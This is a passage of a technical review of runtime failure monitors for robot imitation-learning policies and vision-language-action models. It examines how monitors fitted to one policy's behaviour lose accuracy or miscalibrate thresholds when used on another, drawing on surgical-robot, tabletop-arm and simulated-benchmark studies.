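# Failure monitors trained on one policy and used on another

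## What is a failure monitor, and whose behaviour does it learn from?

A failure monitor is a program that runs alongside a robot or a software agent and raises an alarm when the task is going wrong, so that the machine can stop, try again or hand over to a person. Most of the research concerns robot arms whose control software learned a task from recordings of a human operator. The monitor usually learns from recordings too, often the same ones. But when the control software takes over, it moves a little differently from the operator, ends up in positions the operator never reached, and fails in ways the operator never did. Engineers therefore need to know how well a monitor trained on one agent's behaviour works on another's.

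Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained a failure monitor for the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot for laboratory use. One operator steered the instruments by hand through two simulated tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and two tasks on a real robot with synthetic tissue, pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt. The team recorded 250 attempts at each simulated task and 100 at each real one. They used these recordings to train both a control program, which learned to reproduce the operator's movements from camera images, and the monitor, which learned how the camera picture normally changes over a short stretch of movement. Running alone, the control program failed in 10 of 20 attempts at the needle task and 6 of 20 at the shunt task.

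### Terms and measures

A policy is any rule, human or learned, that chooses actions from observations. In the surgical case, the operator is the demonstrator, the policy whose recorded behaviour supplies the training data. The control program is the deployed policy, the one the monitor is used on. The source policy is the policy that produced the monitor's training data. Here it is also the demonstrator, but it could be another learned policy. A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task.

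Each rollout has a failure label. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as y = 1 if the robot fails to complete the task and y = 0 if it succeeds. The label applies to the whole attempt and does not show when things went wrong. At each step of a rollout, the monitor computes a score from the images and actions so far, and it raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

The false alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts that trigger an alarm at any point, and the miss rate is the share of failed rollouts that trigger none. In the surgical tests, with a camera on the robot's wrist, 2 of 80 successes triggered an alarm (2.5%) and 14 of 320 failures did not trigger one in time to count (4.4%). With a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, the same method gave no false alarms but missed 54% of the failures.

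Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a monitor catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag. For the wrist camera, it is 96.6%. Plain accuracy is misleading when failures are rare. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a towel-folding policy succeeded in 96% of 50 rollouts. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right on 96% of those rollouts, but its balanced accuracy would have been 50%.

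AUROC needs no threshold. If each rollout is scored by its highest monitor score, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.0. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged, but can raise the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold from almost 0% to almost 100%. A monitor used on a new policy may therefore keep a good AUROC and still be useless at its old threshold. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, compute AUROC over single camera frames, so their figures are not directly comparable with the whole-rollout figures of Zhang and colleagues.

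### Two designs

Huang and colleagues trained their monitor on successes alone. A monitor of this design learns what normal execution looks like and treats the unfamiliar as a sign of trouble. Theirs takes four recent camera frames, which an image network has compressed into numbers, together with the next four commanded actions. From the demonstrations it learned which picture should follow. At run time it takes the picture that did follow and runs the learned transformation backwards, into a space where normal outcomes form a bell-shaped cloud around zero. The squared distance from the centre of the cloud is the score. This is one example of a familiarity score, a measure of how closely current observations or actions resemble the training data. (In practice such scores usually count distance, so that a high value means unfamiliar.)

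A familiarity score can be trained without collecting failures, which are hard to stage and hard to list in advance. On a simulated task of fitting a square nut over a peg, Xu and colleagues saw a single policy drop the nut early, drop it late, set it down tilted in several different ways and fail to pick it up at all. But the score relies on the assumption that unfamiliar means wrong. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a fly landing on the table, which appears in no demonstration and does no harm. A rollout may also complete the task in a way the training data do not contain, and a familiarity score cannot distinguish that success from a failure.

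The alternative is a classifier that learns from labelled successes and failures. *SAFE* (2025) describes one for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction to motor actions. The classifier takes the VLA's internal activations as input. Since nobody has marked when the failure happened, each step of a rollout usually gets the label of the whole rollout. The opening seconds of a failed attempt are then labelled as failure even if the robot had done nothing wrong yet, and the classifier has to average out these wrong labels over many rollouts.

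A labelled classifier can in principle learn that an odd-looking detour is harmless if its training set contains enough successful detours. It also needs examples of failure, but demonstrations rarely include any because operators record successful runs. The failures therefore usually come from running a learned policy until it fails. This means the choice of monitor design partly determines whose behaviour the monitor learns from.

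### Three uses of data

A failure monitor requires data for three steps: fitting the score, setting the threshold and testing the result. The data for each step can come from the demonstrator or a learned policy, regardless of the source used for the other steps. When a paper describes its monitor as "trained on demonstrations", this may refer only to the data used to fit the score.

The surgical monitor's score was fitted to the operator's recordings, but its threshold was set from successful rollouts of the control program. To check whether this mattered, Huang and colleagues compared the highest score in each demonstration held back from training with the highest score in each of the program's successful rollouts. The program's rollouts scored as more familiar, even though the monitor had learned from the operator. Across tasks and cameras, their median was 2.2 to 8.4% lower and their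 spread 2.2 to 60.9% narrower. A threshold set from the operator's recordings would probably have been too high for this policy and let more failures through. The differences in the median are modest and come from one operator and one kind of policy, so the direction may well reverse elsewhere.

The source of the failures in the test data also matters. Of the 320 failures in the surgical test set, 90 were the control program's own natural failures and 230 were staged through deliberate interference, such as forcing the gripper open or painting blood over the image. The wrist-camera monitor caught 98.7% of the staged failures but 87.8% of the natural ones, so testing it only on staged failures would have overstated its detection rate.

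Rolland and colleagues relied more on the demonstrator, fitting the score on half of a few dozen expert demonstrations and setting the threshold on the other half. They tested the monitor on BotFails, a dataset of ten household and workshop tasks in which a person steered the robot through both normal and faulty attempts, and on a soldering task that a learned policy carried out by itself. Only the soldering test uses the monitor on a policy other than the one it learned from.

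Some monitors use a score that isn't learned from data. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, build one for robot policies, many of which plan several actions ahead and then replan before the plan has run out. Their score adds up how much successive plans disagree where they overlap. Only the threshold needs data, and that data comes from successful rollouts of the deployed policy. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues instead train a classifier on one learned policy's rollouts and apply it to another's.

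| Arrangement | Score fitted on | Threshold set on | Tested on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator throughout | Demonstrator's successes | Demonstrator's successes | Demonstrator | Rolland and colleagues, BotFails |
| Demonstrator score and threshold | Demonstrator's successes | Demonstrator's successes | Deployed policy | Rolland and colleagues, soldering |
| Demonstrator score, policy threshold | Demonstrator's successes | Deployed policy's successes | Deployed policy | Huang and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
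| No fitted score | Nothing | Deployed policy's successes | Deployed policy | Agia and colleagues |
| Deployed policy throughout | Deployed policy's successes and failures | Deployed policy's successes | Deployed policy | *SAFE* |
| Policy to policy | Another learned policy's successes and failures | Held-out successes | Deployed policy | Zhang and colleagues, cross-policy test |

### Setting the threshold

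Conformal calibration can set the threshold for all these monitors. Given a tolerable false alarm rate α, it uses successful rollouts that played no part in fitting the score to compute a threshold that keeps false alarms below that rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the general rule. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the n calibration scores are sorted from low to high.

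Huang and colleagues used 19 successful rollouts and a target of 5%. Each rollout contributes one number, its highest score. The rule gives 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the 19th smallest of the 19 numbers, which is the largest. A twentieth success from the same source would be as likely as any of the others to have the highest peak, so it would exceed the threshold with probability 1 in 20, matching the 5% target. Nineteen is the smallest number of rollouts that works for this target. With 18, the rule gives position 18.05, which rounds up to 19, and there is no nineteenth score. A 1% target would need 99 successes, which would take a long time to collect on a real robot.

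The 5% false alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and with only 19 rollouts, the rate for any one set can differ considerably from that average. If all 19 scores fall within the lowest 90% of the scores that successes produce, the true false alarm rate exceeds 10%. The chance of this is 0.9 to the 19th power, or about 14%. The recipe also gives no bound on the miss rate, because it doesn't use failures. Random scores would meet the same false alarm target but would be useless for detecting failures.

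Agia and colleagues prove their false alarm bound assuming that future successes come from the same distribution as the calibration successes used to set the threshold. The technical condition, exchangeability, is slightly weaker and requires only that the order of the rollouts carry no information. Assuming the same distribution is reasonable if the calibration rollouts come from the deployed policy and its surroundings stay the same. If they come from a human operator, as in the soldering test, the bound covers the operator's future successes but not the learned policy's, however many demonstrations were used for calibration.

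A threshold can also vary over time, because some phases of a task, such as grasping, produce high scores even when all goes well. Xu and colleagues average the scores of the successful calibration runs at each time step, then add a margin wide enough that a new successful run has the chosen probability of staying below the threshold throughout.

### Compounding error

A learned policy drifts away from its demonstrator even when it copies well. Imitation learning in its simplest form treats the demonstrations as a list of questions and answers: in this state, the expert did that. The learner's own actions, however, determine which states come next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the consequence. Let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's action, measured on states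 that the expert visits. Let the task last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the total expected cost. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The square comes from the learner's inability to recover from a mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. With an error rate of ε per step, the first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a learner that can't recover loses every step from then on. If the error rate is one in a thousand and the task has 100 steps, the learner loses an average of 4.9 steps per attempt, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step. For a task twice as long, the average loss without recovery is 18.8 steps, nearly four times as much.

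This is a worst case. Many robot tasks tolerate small errors, and a gripper that closes a centimetre off may still hold the cup. But the drift still affects current practice. *Rewind-IL* (2026) describes missed contacts and small execution errors that push robots into states the demonstrations cover poorly, where the policy often continues with consistent-looking actions but makes no progress. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that researchers often cite compounding error as a reason for policies to execute several actions per decision, since fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound.

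Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It trains a policy on the demonstrations, runs it and records the states it reaches. The expert labels each state with the right action, and DAgger adds these examples to the dataset, retrains the policy and repeats the process. The training data therefore come to include the states that the learner itself visits. The extra cost then grows as uTε, up to a constant, where ε is now the error of the best policy on the states collected along the way, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the growth is linear in T. If one mistake ruins the task, u can be as large as T, and the growth is again quadratic. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without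 further assumptions no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth, even one that interacts with the expert during training.

A monitor fitted to demonstrations starts with the same mismatch, because its training data follow the expert's state occupancy (how often a policy visits each state), but it is used on states the learner visits. DAgger corrects the mismatch for the policy but not for the monitor. It also adds a difficulty, because each round of retraining produces a new policy to monitor. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) run a modern version of the loop in which a monitor decides when the human should step in. They object that many existing monitors need training or tuning for the particular policy, which must be repeated after each update.

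## Why does a monitor fitted to one policy misjudge another?

Retuning a monitor after every policy update takes robot time, so it helps to know what goes out of date. Even if the robot, task and room stay the same, a monitor can misjudge a new policy for four separate reasons. The new policy may visit states on which the monitor has little data. It may be more or less likely to fail from a state that both policies visit. It may fail in ways the source policy never did. And the monitor may rely on features of the source policy's behavior, such as its speed, that are unrelated to success. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the others.

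### States the source policy rarely visited

When a learned policy drifts from its demonstrator's path, the monitor still produces a score, but that score has little basis in the monitor's training data.

By design, a familiarity score usually rises on observations unlike those it was fitted to. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, a 2025 paper, describes one such score built from two neural networks. The first stays frozen, and the second learns to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful rollouts. The score is the size of the second network's error, which is larger on unfamiliar observations. But the paper also notes that recent policies often cope with brief, mild excursions into unfamiliar situations, especially after training on a lot of data. A monitor fitted only to an operator's narrow path will raise false alarms when a policy leaves that path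 but still copes. The paper avoids many of these false alarms by fitting its score to successful rollouts of the policy itself.

If the score estimates risk instead of familiarity, it can be too high or too low. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) reports a case of the dangerous error, a score that is too low. The experiment used a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top. A safety policy first learned to keep the system stable, while a set of networks learned to estimate how long that policy would need to bring the cart back to a stable position. A second policy then learned to drive the cart to chosen places, and the safety policy took over whenever the estimated risk passed a threshold.

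In the main cart experiment, every mistake happened while the safety policy was in control, so the switch to it had come too late. In a typical failure, the networks disagreed sharply just before the mistake, which suggests that training had covered those states poorly. The driving policy had entered them because it was pursuing a different goal. Results also varied widely with the pretraining. One safety policy allowed no mistakes in three runs, while the worst allowed more than 25. Errors in the estimate may not explain all of this, since a safety policy with little practice in a state will also steer badly there.

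### The same state, a different chance of failure

Data from the unfamiliar states would not be enough if that data came from a policy other than the one being monitored, because the chance of failing from a given state depends on the actions the policy takes next.

Reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error, has a formal version of this. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train what they call a safety critic. Let I(s) be 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. The critic Q^π(s, a) estimates the chance of eventual failure after taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. It satisfies

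Q^π(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q^π(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next state, which depends on the physics of the environment, and a′ is the next action, which π chooses. E is the average over both. If s is already a failure, Q^π is 1. Otherwise it is the average of Q^π one step later, multiplied by a discount γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, Q^π is the probability of eventual failure. With the paper's default of 0.7, a certain failure ten steps away counts as about 0.03, so the critic's output mostly reflects failures in the near future.

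Averaging Q^π over the actions that π would take in s gives V^π(s), the chance of failure from that state. Q^π and V^π are called value functions, and each is specific to one policy. Two policies can have the same physics and definition of failure but choose different next actions a′, so their values can differ in the same state, even after the same first action. A monitor trained to predict failure from a source policy's rollouts learns to estimate that policy's V. More rollouts from the source policy make the estimate more precise, but it is still an estimate of the source policy's V.

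(In most manipulation tasks, failure means not finishing in time. The state s then has to include the time left, because a missed grasp with ten seconds to go is worse than one with a minute to go.)

Now take a checkpoint that every episode passes through. The overall failure rate of π is

F(π) = Σ d_π(s) · V^π(s),

where the sum runs over states and d_π(s) is the share of episodes that are in state s at the checkpoint. A change of policy can alter both factors.

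### A missed grasp in numbers

Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup, and the checkpoint comes just after its first grasp attempt. The demonstrator misses in 5% of episodes and then usually tries again, so only 10% of its misses end in failure. The deployed policy misses in 30% of episodes and fails after 80% of those misses. When the first grasp succeeds, each policy fails 2% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 2.4% for the demonstrator and 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 25.4% for the deployed policy.

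| Visit rates from | Failure chances from | Misses | Fails after a miss | Fails otherwise | Fails overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | Demonstrator | 5% | 10% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Deployed policy | Demonstrator | 30% | 10% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Demonstrator | Deployed policy | 5% | 80% | 2% | 5.9% |
| Deployed policy | Deployed policy | 30% | 80% | 2% | 25.4% |

An engineer who has only the demonstrator's data might reweight it so that missed grasps count as often as they occur under the deployed policy. Weighted calibration is based on this idea. Here it raises the estimated failure rate from 2.4% to 4.4%, which recovers 2 of the 23 percentage points separating the two policies. Correcting only the failure chances recovers 3.5 points. The other 17.5 appear only when both are corrected, because the additional misses are also more likely to end in failure under the deployed policy.

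Suppose a monitor's score is the demonstrator's chance of failure, which is 10% after a missed grasp and 2% otherwise. An alarm set to go off at 50% never does, even though the new policy fails after four out of five missed grasps.

Setting the threshold from the demonstrator's successes can help, depending on the false alarm target. Misses occur in 4.6% of those successes, so with a 5% target and enough calibration data, the monitor can sound after every miss. It then catches 94% of the deployed policy's failures and gives a false alarm on 8% of that policy's successes. With a 1% target, sounding after every miss would cause too many false alarms, so the monitor never sounds.

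This would not show up in AUROC, which rises from 0.58 on the demonstrator to 0.93 on the deployed policy. It rises because the monitor still scores a miss higher than a clean grasp, and misses now account for nearly all the failures.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. Suppose the source policy is a script that closes the gripper, continues whether or not it is holding anything, and fails after 80% of its misses. The deployed policy misses more often, in 30% of episodes, but it retries well and fails after only 10% of those misses. An alarm after every miss goes off in 1.1% of the script's successful episodes but 28% of the deployed policy's, and nine out of ten of the deployed policy's alarms are false. Without reweighting, the script's 5.9% failure rate is a fairly close estimate of the deployed policy's 4.4%, but reweighting by visit rates raises the estimate to 25.4%.

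Srinivasan and colleagues describe this kind of false alarm in safety critics. A critic trained on everything a policy did while learning also learns from its early, reckless versions, so a cautious action looks dangerous because reckless ones followed it in the data. To address this, they let the critic veto risky actions during data collection and trained it on a smaller store of recent rollouts. In an implementation note, they say this more on-policy sampling seemed to give better estimates of the failure probability, but they don't report the estimation error.

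In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) make use of the same bias. Their critic starts from recordings that consist largely of safety violations, so it overestimates risk at first. They see this as useful protection while a new policy is still learning, and they keep updating the critic on that policy's own experience so that the excess caution wears off. Without these updates, a monitor would stay too cautious.

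### Does recovery really depend on who is acting?

The missed-grasp figures are invented, but researchers can estimate a policy's chance of success from a given point in simulation. They save the simulator's state partway through an attempt, restart from it several times and count the successes. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) does this for OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, with four restarts from each of 838 points in 51 failed runs. OpenVLA uses only the current image and the instruction, so restoring the simulator is enough; a policy with memory would need its memory restored as well. In the original runs, the policy always took its most likely action, and doing so again would reproduce the same failure. The restarts therefore sample among likely actions, which strictly speaking makes them rollouts of a slightly different policy.

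To compare six policies on RoboTwin, a simulated two-armed robot, *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts them from the same states. Annotators marked the point where each failed run from four of these policies went wrong and did not recover. The benchmark replays the recorded actions up to that point, then hands control to a candidate policy with a new allowance of steps. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which each policy then completed the task. Bold figures are for policies starting from their own failures.

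| Failed runs of | X-VLA | LingBot-VLA | SmolVLA | π0.5 | Fast-WAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA (24 states) | **18** | 42 | 58 | 48 | 40 | 54 |
| LingBot-VLA (37) | 59 | **20** | 49 | 50 | 54 | 70 |
| SmolVLA (83) | 43 | 58 | **17** | 32 | 61 | 60 |
| π0.5 (56) | 67 | 38 | 35 | **15** | 32 | 54 |

Every policy does worst on its own failures by a wide margin, but part of that margin comes from how the states were chosen. Each row contains only runs that its own policy had failed, so even six equally good policies with some randomness in their actions would tend to do worse on their own failures. The benchmark also kept only states from which the four source policies succeeded in 2 to 18 of 20 attempts, with five attempts per policy. This removed the states from which these policies almost never succeeded, which made the other policies look better.

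Comparing Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA is fairer, because neither produced any of the failures or was used in the screening. Over all 200 states, LingBot-VA completed the task 59.5% of the time and Fast-WAM 49.3%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0 to 20 points, so on average the two may not differ much.

Their recovery rates differ a great deal by type of error, though. When the arm was badly positioned while approaching an object (44 states), LingBot-VA recovered 86% of the time and Fast-WAM 50%. When it was badly positioned while placing the object (23 states), LingBot-VA recovered 22% of the time and Fast-WAM 65%. These are small groups, and only two of nine, but gaps this large are unlikely to be chance. A monitor that had learned LingBot-VA's failure chances would rank placing errors as more dangerous, but Fast-WAM is more likely to fail after approach errors. A lower threshold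 could have fixed the monitor in the missed-grasp example, where the ranking still held for the new policy, but no threshold can fix a wrong ranking.

The pattern is weaker on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. There are only 5 to 16 states per source policy, and UnifoLM recovered from 72% of its own failures. Overall success rate is also a poor guide to recovery on this benchmark. UnifoLM succeeded more often than π0.5 from the normal starting position (98.8% versus 94.2%), but less often from the full set of 200 LIBERO recovery states (48.0% versus 64.4%), which also includes disturbed and deliberately constructed states.

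A person taking over at the recovery point succeeded in 82% of 50 LIBERO scenarios. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FailPoint-X*, tested human takeovers on a larger scale. They ran one trained copy of π0.5 on ten families of simulated tasks and counted a run as failed if it took more than 1.5 times the average demonstration length. For each failure, an annotator marked a short interval in which the run had begun to go wrong. An operator then took control at ten random moments within that interval and tried to finish the task. The operator succeeded in 88.8% of roughly 2,800 attempts.

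The unchanged policy, restarted from the middle of such intervals, succeeded 22.2% of the time at the three easier difficulty levels and 7.6% at the two harder ones. The comparison with the operator is imperfect because the policy faced a separate set of failures from the same tasks and had a limit of 1,200 steps, while the operator had 1,800. Raising the policy's limit to 1,800 only increased the 22.2% to 23.2%. Some of the operator's starting moments may also have come just before the actual mistake, and there was only one operator. Even with generous allowance for these differences, the person failed about one time in nine and the policy more than three times in four. The 10% and 80% in the missed-grasp example are therefore plausible.

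FailPoint-X also compares two copies of the policy, both trained further and restarted from the same 240 easier failure points. The copy trained on the operator's recoveries succeeded 51.9% of the time. The other had the same number of training updates on the old demonstrations and succeeded 22.5% of the time, so additional training alone does not explain the gain. One round of fine-tuning on the recoveries had cut the chance of failure from these states from 78% to 48%. A monitor with accurate estimates for the original policy would have substantially overestimated the fine-tuned policy's chance of failure.

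An estimate of a policy's own chance of failure can warn of trouble, but whether intervening will help depends on the chance that whoever or whatever takes over will also fail. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) examined 66 failures of the VLA OpenVLA-OFT on a version of LIBERO with changes to things like lighting and camera angle. In 14 of the failed runs, there was at least one checkpoint from which the robot still had at least an even chance of success if the policy simply carried on. That number rose to 34 if the robot could also use a fixed recovery routine (pause, let go if necessary, pull back and try again). In some other conditions, the same routine made things worse.

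### Failures that the source data do not contain

Policies also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make, even when they learn from the same demonstrations. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, trained four policies on the same 100 human demonstrations per task and ran each policy 20 times on each of four tasks with a cheap tabletop arm. Failures often involved what they call a state mismatch, in which the robot continues as if an earlier step had worked, for instance by transporting an object it never picked up. State mismatches occurred in 98% of the failures of ACT, a policy without large-scale pretraining, but in only 46% of π0.5's failures. Imprecise alignment contributed to 15% of ACT's failures and to none of the 39 failures of a third policy, Wall-X.

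A classifier trained on Wall-X's rollouts would have had no example of misalignment to learn from. Wall-X may still make this mistake, since a type that accounts for 7% of failures would be absent from about one in seventeen samples of 39 failures.

Human demonstrations leave a wider gap because they contain hardly any failures of any type. *Guardian* (2025) tries to fill it by creating failure examples from successful real-robot recordings. One method keeps the instruction but replaces the picture taken after the action with the one taken before it, so that the robot seems to have achieved nothing. This easily produces correctly labelled examples of a robot making no progress, but it can't show how a half-held cup slips. *Guardian* describes current image-editing models as too physically unreliable to generate such scenes. The types of failure in the training set are therefore the ones its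 designers thought of.

A familiarity score will catch a new type of failure if that type looks strange, but some types don't. Yu and Qiu saw repetition loops, in which the robot repeats a movement without making progress, in more than 90% of the failures of each of the four policies. Each repetition can look much like an ordinary approach to the object. No successful demonstration contains ten of these approaches in a row, but a score computed from a few recent frames can't reflect how many came before.

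### Quirks of the source policy

The monitor can also learn to rely on the wrong features in states and failures that its data cover well. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term shortcut learning for a model's reliance on features that correlate with the right answer but don't really predict it. The habits of the source policy and of the people who recorded it produce many such features.

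A monitor can misjudge a new policy if it relies on elapsed time. In the RESCUE experiments, all failures ran until the time limit of 220 steps, whereas an attempt ended as soon as it succeeded. A monitor can do well on data like these by treating lateness as failure, but that rule can cause false alarms when the policy is slower. In FailPoint-X, a copy of the original policy trained on human takeovers had picked up the operator's slower movements. An alarm at 1.1 times the average demonstration length would have falsely flagged about 23% of the original policy's successes from normal starting positions and 97% of the copy's successes (59 of 61).

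In some of its simulated tests, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) keeps the monitor from using attempt length to predict failure by giving it only the first few frames of each attempt. Within those frames, attempt length alone has an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. The physical robot tests had a different problem because the operator stopped failing attempts early. Only 9 to 14% of the frames in a failed recording, about two seconds, came after the failure began. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on the other, while a comparable monitor in simulation, with equally few recordings, reached a median of 0.86 to 1.00. The paper attributes the difference to how much of each failure was recorded. Recordings that are cut short show little of what a failure looks like when nobody intervenes, which is what the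 monitor will have to detect in use.

Mixing data sources can also create a shortcut. If all the successes in a training set come from a human operator and all the failures from a learned policy, a classifier can separate them perfectly by telling human movement from machine movement. In use, it would then flag the learned policy's successes as well as its failures.

A monitor that relies on behavior patterns specific to its training sources will still pass the usual test on held-out rollouts, because those rollouts come from the same sources and share the same patterns. Testing the monitor on a policy that was not in its training data, as *ReAP* (2026) does, is a better way to detect this reliance.

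## How much accuracy is lost when a monitor moves to a new policy?

To measure the loss directly, researchers train a monitor on one policy's rollouts, run it on another's, and compare its score with that of a monitor trained on the second policy. Without that baseline, a low score could mean that the second policy's failures are hard to detect. In the few tests of this kind, the loss ranges from nothing to almost everything the monitor had learned, and it can depend heavily on which of the two policies the monitor was trained on.

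### Three policies on one robot arm

Zhang and colleagues tested their monitor, Foresight, on the widest set of policy swaps. Foresight takes eight recent camera frames and the block of actions the policy is about to execute. A video network, pretrained on internet footage and left unchanged, compresses the frames. A second network, trained on robot rollouts, predicts how the compressed frames will change if the robot takes those actions. A small Transformer uses the sequence of predictions to produce a failure score between 0 and 1 at each step. Foresight doesn't use the policy's internals, so a trained copy can run on any policy that produces images and actions.

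The real-robot tests ran three policies (ACT, π0.5 and SmolVLA, a compact VLA) on a small tabletop arm. Each policy made 40 attempts at each of three tasks, mostly putting objects into a basket. Zhang and colleagues describe these rollouts as teleoperated in their main text, which would mean a person steered the arm. However, they write in the appendix that they collected the ACT attempts with a trained ACT policy, and they list the number of policy calls and the success rate for all three policies. The tests therefore compare learned policies with one another. The mention of teleoperation may refer to the demonstrations used to train the policies.

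In the table, "own baseline" is the AUROC of a monitor trained on the policy being tested. The last row comes from LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated household tasks, and uses 500 rollouts per policy. π0-FAST is another VLA.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC after the move | Own baseline | Balanced accuracy after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | ACT | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| SmolVLA | ACT | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
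| π0.5 | SmolVLA | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| ACT | π0.5 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| π0-FAST | OpenVLA | 0.64 | – | 0.90 |

Moving a monitor to ACT hardly reduced its AUROC, but ACT's monitor scored 0.56 on π0.5, barely better than guessing. Only about 23 of π0.5's 120 rollouts succeeded, so that score has a standard error of roughly 0.07. The drop of 0.31 is still far too large to be noise. The drop of 0.12 on SmolVLA is less certain because the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.09 across the three rounds of cross-validation.

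On ACT, the SmolVLA monitor still ranked failures above successes well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but its threshold transferred less well, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.73. If failures and successes had bell-shaped scores with equal spread, that AUROC would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.84. Very small calibration sets may have contributed to the gap. Under the paper's standard split, only ten of a policy's 120 rollouts go to calibration, and the conformal rule uses only the successes among them, about four for SmolVLA and two for π0.5. With four successes, the rule can't guarantee a false alarm rate below 20%.

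Zhang and colleagues suggest that a monitor trained on π0.5 transfers well to ACT because π0.5's rollouts contain more varied behavior, including recoveries. In their example, the robot should pick up a toy lion and then a banana. ACT or SmolVLA may fail after missing the lion, while π0.5 may pick up the banana first and then return for the lion. A monitor trained on ACT has few examples of success after a missed lion, so it may classify π0.5's detour as a failure.

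This is plausible, but they offer it as a possible reason and don't count the recoveries. It also doesn't fit the SmolVLA result well. If SmolVLA fails in the same way as ACT, a monitor trained on π0.5 should work about as well on both, but its AUROC was 0.94 on ACT and 0.67 on SmolVLA.

ACT may be easy to monitor, which would help explain the high scores on it. Zhang and colleagues also trained four other monitors on each policy's own rollouts, and three of the four did best on ACT. But this would not explain why the monitor trained on ACT did so badly on other policies.

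Part of that failure could come from the mix of tasks. ACT succeeded in about half its attempts at two tasks but in only 8% at the third, which involved Lego. With all tasks pooled, a monitor that had learned only that Lego attempts fail would have an AUROC of 0.70 on ACT, but 0.52 on π0.5, which did about equally badly at all three tasks. The Lego task also differed between the policies, since ACT had to pick up one box, while π0.5 had to put a block and a cleaner into the basket. Attempts lasted 12 policy calls for ACT and 14 for π0.5, so ACT's monitor had no training data for π0.5's last two calls.

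### How can AUROC be 0.64 and balanced accuracy 0.90?

The LIBERO-Long result looks contradictory, and it would be if the monitor used a single fixed threshold. Suppose a threshold on each rollout's highest score flags a share *a* of failures and does not flag a share *b* of successes. A random failure then scores above the threshold and a random success below it with probability *a* × *b*, so AUROC is at least *a* × *b*. A balanced accuracy of 0.90 means that *a* + *b* = 1.8. Since neither share can exceed 1, the smallest possible product is 1 × 0.8, and AUROC would have to be at least 0.80.

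The two figures come from different decision rules. Zhang and colleagues calculate AUROC from each rollout's highest score, and balanced accuracy with a threshold that changes over time. Suppose every successful rollout scores 0.2 for most of the task and 0.8 during the final placement, while every failed one scores 0.6 throughout. Judged by their highest scores, all the successes look worse than all the failures, so AUROC is 0. But a threshold of 0.4 that rises to 0.9 for the final placement separates them perfectly.

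The 0.90 is also somewhat inflated because Zhang and colleagues tried 15 false alarm targets, from 2% to 90%, and kept the one with the best balanced accuracy across the cross-validation rounds. An engineer without labelled failures from the new policy couldn't choose the target this way.

The low AUROC may again be partly due to the tasks. π0-FAST completed one task in all 50 attempts and another, putting two moka pots on a stove, in one of 50. OpenVLA's results were more even, with 32 and 16 successes on the same two tasks. Based on the published success rates, a monitor that ignored the robot and scored every rollout by π0-FAST's failure rate on that task would have an AUROC over all ten tasks of 0.86 on π0-FAST and 0.55 on OpenVLA. Foresight's AUROCs are 0.89 and 0.64.

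A high same-policy AUROC pooled over tasks of very different difficulty is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can recognize failure, since the monitor could score well by recognizing tasks. This doesn't show that Foresight works that way. Some of the apparent loss on a new policy may be the loss of this shortcut. Computing AUROC within each task and then averaging would remove the problem.

### Swapping OpenVLA and π0

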